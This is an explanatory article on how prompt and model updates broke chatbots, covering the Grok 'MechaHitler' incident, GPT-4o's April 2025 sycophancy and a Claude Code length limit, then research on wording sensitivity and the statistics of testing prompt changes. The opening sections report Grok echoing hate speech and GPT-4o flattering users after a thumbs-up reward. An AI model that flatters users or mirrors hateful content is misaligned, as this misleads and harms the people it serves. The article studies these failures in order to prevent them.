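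In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code added outdated instructions to the text Grok received, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause partly by removing lines and checking how the replies changed, a method called ablation, and blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

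A bicycle shop could easily write "match the customer's tone" in its chatbot's prompt. On X, an instruction to match tone led Grok to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. Polite test messages would probably not have revealed the problem.

Early reports blamed a different line. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The revised prompt that The Decoder quoted after the apology included the line again, with an added requirement for empirical evidence. The line's return fits xAI's claim that other lines were the main cause, but outsiders could not repeat its tests on the full system. Czopek (2025), in *Why does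 Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too.

The incident then led to another. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again, adding a line requiring responses to come from independent analysis.

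### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o became too agreeable in April 2025, mainly because of a new version of the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

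OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was a quick first repair, like the line about goblins later added to Codex's prompt.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee who had initially blamed the prompt, as saying that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy of the earlier prompt includes an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", which resembles one of the instructions xAI blamed in July. The prompt may well have made the problem worse. But if it had been the only cause, editing it should have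 been enough, and OpenAI would not have needed to restore the old model.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time and conceded that a single default personality could not suit them all.

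### A length limit in Claude Code

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it also added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt because the model tended to write too much. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no loss of quality.

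Users were already complaining that Claude had become worse. Anthropic investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had already lowered the default reasoning effort in March, and a bug later that month kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Neither change involved the prompt's wording. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Random sampling makes this harder, because a user who gets one bad reply can't tell whether the product has changed or the reply was bad by chance.

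### When the wording changes but the meaning does not

The length limit gave Claude a new instruction. A developer who only rewords an old one may also change the replies.

Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording and format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In another study from that year, the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B were 45 points apart.

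The differences are usually smaller in more recent models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of six multiple-choice tests in ways that should not affect the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the tests.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
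|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical change because they come from the worst change in each group. The researchers also ran each version only once, so random variation may account for some of the losses. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, and newer models have replaced both it and Opus 4.5. Step-by-step reasoning made Opus 4.5 more accurate, but its loss from typos and similar changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

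In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. But their synonyms don't always preserve the meaning. In one example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a person who knew the theory hesitate. On open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50, most models lost less than two points.

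Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from crude scoring. A program that looks for an exact answer may reject a correct reply that is worded differently. The researchers tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 on one science test.

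Their objection is convincing for average scores, but individual answers did change in their own data. People checked a sample of the answers and found that for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the answer was right. Sadrieh found something similar in four smaller models, where one wording was rarely best or worst for every question. The bicycle shop could therefore reword its prompt, see the same score and still start giving wrong answers to customers who used to get right ones.

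The judge can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, but a team that changes its judge's instructions while testing a new prompt may struggle to tell which change moved the score.

Most of this research changed the test questions rather than the system prompts. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories, compared system prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 50 sample cases. The choice of system prompt had no systematic effect on failures. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object, and found no reliable change in four models' choices.

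Agents without a clear task may be much more sensitive to rewording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents open-ended prompts and then reworded them, with ten runs per version. In 60% of runs with the original prompt for an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs with one rewording and in all ten with another. The pilot was small, but a change from none to all in ten runs is very unlikely to be chance. An agent with no assigned goal may depend on small cues to decide what to do, whereas a question with two options limits what a rewording can affect.

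### How many test conversations a change needs

Suppose the shop's chatbot fails in 1% of conversations and the shop wants to know whether a new prompt makes this worse. The number of test conversations it needs with each prompt is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates under the old and new prompts. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same two standards in its worked example.

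| Failure rate under the new prompt | Test conversations per prompt | Extra failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | about 85 | 100,000 |
| 3% | about 770 | 20,000 |
| 2% | about 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 1.5% | about 7,700 | 5,000 |
| 1.1% | about 163,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 test conversations per prompt, the shop would probably notice a rise of ten percentage points but miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

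*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) likewise calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. Checking a complex agent once on 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 trials and, at $5 to $15 per trial, cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials used simpler agents and cost about three cents each.

A team can save money with sequential testing, which means stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A very bad prompt then fails after a few trials. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this reduced the number of trials by 78%, though the result comes from one researcher testing his own tool. The verdict can also be "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence to pass or fail a change.

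*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a much smaller number. It calculates that nine runs per agent can detect a 2% improvement with 80% probability, and that 15 runs raise the probability to 95%. But each of these runs covers a whole set of tasks, so nine runs of a 500-task test would mean 4,500 attempts.

Comparing the two prompts on the same questions makes a test more sensitive at no extra cost, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. If A and B are the scores on one question under the two prompts, then

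Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The model tends to fail the hardest questions with either prompt, so the covariance is usually positive and the difference in scores is less noisy. Suppose the model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right with each prompt. If the results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 0.9 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require four times as many questions.

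Asking the same few questions repeatedly is less useful. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers a model that gives the same result every time. Each repeat adds no information, but if a statistical test counts repeats as independent evidence, adding more of them can make a difference look increasingly significant. The shop can avoid this by averaging the repeats for each question before comparing the questions.

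### Choosing tests and releasing a change

An edit can damage one kind of conversation while barely changing the overall failure rate. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 test conversations concern refunds, and an edit raises the failure rate in those from 1% to 21%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 2%, which is easy to miss, but about ten refund conversations fail instead of one or none. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tests groups of related cases, called slices, because a single failure may be due to chance and an overall average is too coarse.

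*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The team checks the replies for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, but doesn't require them to match the old replies word for word. It then accepts the change or goes back to the previous version. To go back reliably, it needs a record of each prompt version and the model used with it.

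Past failures are hard to reproduce when an agent's tools now return different results. *Chronicle* (2026) solves this by replaying a recorded run, rerunning only the part the developer has changed and taking the rest from the recording. On six recorded failures, its tests caught every version without the fix and accepted the repaired ones. Six cases is a small sample, and a recording can only protect against failures that have already happened.

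Teams should test the complete text that reaches the model. A review of Grok's prompt file alone might have missed the outdated instructions that other code added in July. Testing without the system prompt can instead make problems look worse than they are in use. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for odd habits that training had given Claude models, and found that Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

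In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new prompt first. If 1% of a million conversations use it, an edit that breaks every conversation causes 10,000 failures instead of a million. An edit that doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2% causes about 200 failures in those 10,000 conversations, compared with about 100 expected under the old prompt, with a standard deviation of 10. Few test sets are large enough to show such an increase so clearly.

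The developer still has to recognise the failures. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the users' ratings favoured the sycophancy that turned out to be the problem. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's personality can block a launch.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and checks the effect of individual lines. It also applies instructions written for one model only to that model. It will give changes that might reduce the quality of the work a longer trial period and release them gradually. These measures address what went wrong in April, but the company has not published figures on how many bad changes they catch.

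Restoring an old prompt is quick once somebody has found the fault. The length limit lasted four days because Anthropic took that long to identify it as the fault. A shorter prompt has fewer lines to check, and Willison reports that Anthropic has cut Claude Code's prompt by 80%. He also reports that long lists of prohibitions can worsen the latest models' results.

### Letting software improve the prompt

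In automatic prompt optimisation, software proposes many versions of a prompt, tests them and keeps the best. Sadrieh describes several methods. One replaces individual words based on how much they affect results on sample tasks. Another adds errors to the input, then has a language model revise the prompt until the prompt works despite them. The search must start again when the task changes, and the model remains as sensitive to wording as before.

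The winning prompt in such a search usually looks better than it is. Suppose software tests 20 prompts that are all 80% accurate, each on a different set of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is 4 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average through luck. The developer should test the winner again on questions the search has not used.

Real improvements can also be hard to confirm. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise the program and instructions that guided them in a set of games. Across 27 separate series of revisions, the gains and losses had a standard deviation of about 12 points. With that much variation, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if the gain is at least about 6.4 to 6.7 points. The paper estimates that most of the variation comes from differences between the series,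 in which case playing each version more often would help only a little.

A company that trains its own model can make it less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction and found that the phrasings often pushed the same weight in opposite directions. In models where all the weights could be adjusted, resolving these conflicts during training nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. The bicycle shop can't do this with a rented model, but it could put each question to the model in several phrasings and combine the answers, which would require extra calls.
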